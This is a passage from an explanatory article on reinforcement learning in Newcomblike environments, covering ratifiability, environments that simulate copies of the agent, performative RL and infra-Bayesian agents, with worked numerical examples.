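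But they also constructed a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which such a learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Close to that policy, an action earns more when the agent takes it more often. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, for example, the average rewards are about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The learner therefore favours the first action even more, which moves it further from the ratifiable policy. Learners may also never settle in rock-paper-scissors if the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. They kept switching between moves in simulations, but it is only a conjecture that they never settle.

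The share of rounds spent on each action may settle even when the policy never does. For one-state problems and learners whose exploration fades away, Bell and colleagues prove that all actions that keep a lasting share of the rounds must be equally good, where each action is judged by the reward the agent gets if it always takes that action. In the two-box game, always taking one action earns 10 and always taking the other earns 1, so if the shares settle, one action must take up nearly all the rounds.

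A learner need not end up taking both boxes. Suppose an ε-greedy learner takes its favoured action 90% of the time, and moves an action's estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. For simplicity, let each reward equal its average. While the learner favours the closed box, p is 0.9, so taking only that box earns 9 and taking both earns 10. Occasionally trying both eventually raises the estimate for that action to 9.1, and the learner switches. Now p is 0.1 and taking both earns only 2, so after one round the estimate drops to 8.39 and the learner switches back. It then has to try both five more times, which takes about 50 rounds, before it switches again. It therefore takes only the closed box in most rounds, although its policy never settles on that action.

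This happens because the estimates pool rounds played under different policies. The policy is a common cause of the action and the contents of the box, so a record that covers several policies is confounded, like the hospital's database. Over 100 rounds with p = 0.9 and 100 with p = 0.1, taking only the closed box earns 8.2 on average and taking both boxes earns 2.8, even though taking both earns 1 more within each set of 100. In this game, the confounded averages happen to favour the better policy.

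### Environments that simulate or copy the agent

A predictor could also run a copy of the agent in a situation that never arises. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents 25 simple environments that do this. In one, a room contains a button a quarter of the time. If there is a button, the agent earns 1 for pressing it and loses 1 otherwise. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would press it and earns 1 if it wouldn't.

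Always pressing the button earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pressing it earns 0.5. But an agent that sees a button always does better by pressing it, so only pressing is ratifiable. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 after 100,000 steps.

This environment responds only to the agent's current policy. Another rewards the agent for doing what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. It determines this by training a second copy of the agent on the same history with the rewards set to zero. Two agents with the same current policy could get different rewards if they would have learned different policies without rewards. The environment therefore responds to how the agent learns, and a model of it must include the agent's learning rule as well as its policy.

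Alexander and colleagues also tried a modification that makes an agent repeat one fixed action if its history contains anything it would not have done. This never affects the agent's real behaviour, but it simplifies its simulated behaviour, which can make the environment easier to predict. All four algorithms scored higher on average over the 25 environments and their opposites, in which every reward changes sign. The largest increase was from 0.07 to 0.33. An environment could just as easily penalise agents that do this, so the gain depends on which environments are in the test.

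The other player in a game can also be a copy of the agent. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. If both are copies that cooperate with probability q and choose their actions independently, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 4q + 1. Defecting is always better, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, even though it earns 1 and always cooperating would earn 3. As with the boxes, the answer reverses if the copies also share their random numbers. Their actions then always match, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

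Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its action as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself. Treating actions as evidence was a mistake in the prize-or-frog game because the imitator's choice had no connection with the prize, but here the two agents' choices are connected because the same program makes both.

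The agent must consider the true world possible, and that world contains other agents with beliefs about the agent. When the agent adds another agent's policy to the possibilities it considers, its beliefs change. Its own best policy may then change too, possibly to one the other agent does not consider. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a set of beliefs without this gap exists for an idealised agent that considers every computable world.

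### When people adapt to a deployed policy

A recommendation system can change what its users want, and a pricing program can change how its customers shop. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models such cases by giving each policy π its own MDP, M(π), with its own rewards and transition kernel. It extends *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

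A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the MDP it produces, and performatively optimal if no other policy earns more reward when each is evaluated in the MDP it produces. Stability is essentially equivalent to strong ratifiability. A ratifiable policy seems to be an equilibrium, although Mandal and colleagues remark that the model of Bell and colleagues has no notion of one.

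The paper's example shows that a stable policy can earn less than another policy. Suppose a video service recommends documentaries with probability θ and comedies otherwise. As θ rises, viewers tire of documentaries and enjoy comedies more, so a documentary earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and a comedy earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. Comedies earn more whenever θ is above zero, so the stable policy recommends only comedies and earns 0.5. With θ = 0.25, the service would earn an average of 0.525.

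Companies often deploy a policy, collect new data and train again. Mandal and colleagues prove that this process approaches a stable policy if the environment doesn't respond too strongly to the policy and the training objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. Each round of retraining then changes the policy less than the last. With ten states, a discount rate of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the guarantee requires a penalty coefficient above about two million, which would make the penalty far outweigh the rewards. Retraining may still reach a stable policy with a much smaller penalty.

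In the two-box game, retraining an agent that takes only the closed box produces an agent that takes both boxes, and further retraining doesn't change its policy.

### Comparing whole policies

A learner can avoid this by comparing policies instead of actions. In the two-box game, playing many rounds with p = 0.5 and many with p = 0.6 gives average rewards of 5.5 and 6.4, so increasing p is worthwhile. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use such comparisons to estimate which small change to the policy would raise its reward most. They prove that their method gets close to a performatively optimal policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which they describe as the first such result. Their proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every state comes up often enough,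 and that a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the environment's response.

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also compares whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that doesn't always assign probabilities to the possibilities. The agent calculates the lowest average reward each policy could earn in any environment the agent considers possible, and chooses the policy whose lowest average reward is highest.

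They tested it on the two-box game with a predictor of accuracy α, which predicts that the agent will take only the closed box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The policy then earns

10 × (p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + 1 − p

This rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent correctly took only the closed box above that threshold and both boxes below it. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to guard against. Any agent that compared policies with this formula would have made the same choices.

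The other experiments test caution in environments that don't respond to the policy. In one, two slot-machine arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but in a risky world the better arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian agent that does, and measured each agent's total expected loss relative to the best policy for the true world.

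| Share of worlds that are risky | Share the Bayesian agent expects | Median loss, Bayesian | Median loss, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution helps a lot if the Bayesian agent's expectations are badly wrong, but hurts performance if they are right and the world is usually safe. All these problems have a single state and a small set of possible environments, so it is unknown how well the method would work for a car in traffic.

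### The cost of adding the policy to the state

Newcomblike processes still satisfy the Markov property if we add the policy to the state, along with everything the agent uses to update it. The same was true of the learning robot in the corridor. In some environments the state must include more. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) considers cases where the next environment depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy, as when drivers take months to notice that a car drives timidly.

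The larger state is much harder to learn from. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten probabilities. Even if we round each to the nearest tenth, there are 11¹⁰ possible policies, or about 26 billion. An agent that learns gradually may never have exactly the same policy twice.

Knowing its policy also doesn't give the agent a reason to change it. At p = 0.9, taking both boxes still gives a reward 1 higher in the current round. Taking only the closed box is better only if it keeps p high in later rounds, so the agent would have to understand how its present action affects its future policy. A simpler approach is to make the choice of p the action. The reward is then 9p + 1, and an ordinary learner can discover that p = 1 is best.

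But testing a policy takes much longer than testing an action. A car can test a careful manoeuvre in seconds, whereas to test a policy of careful driving, its maker has to deploy it and wait for other drivers to learn that the car drives carefully. Bell and colleagues mention that training a network to predict a policy's return from a description of the policy might save time, because the network could estimate the returns of untried policies. They leave open how practical this would be.

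The state may not need to include the whole policy. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to its actions. If other drivers also respond to how often it gives way at junctions, but to nothing else about its policy, adding that frequency to the state is enough. The designer would still have to find out what drivers respond to, and couldn't learn this from records of cars that all gave way equally often.
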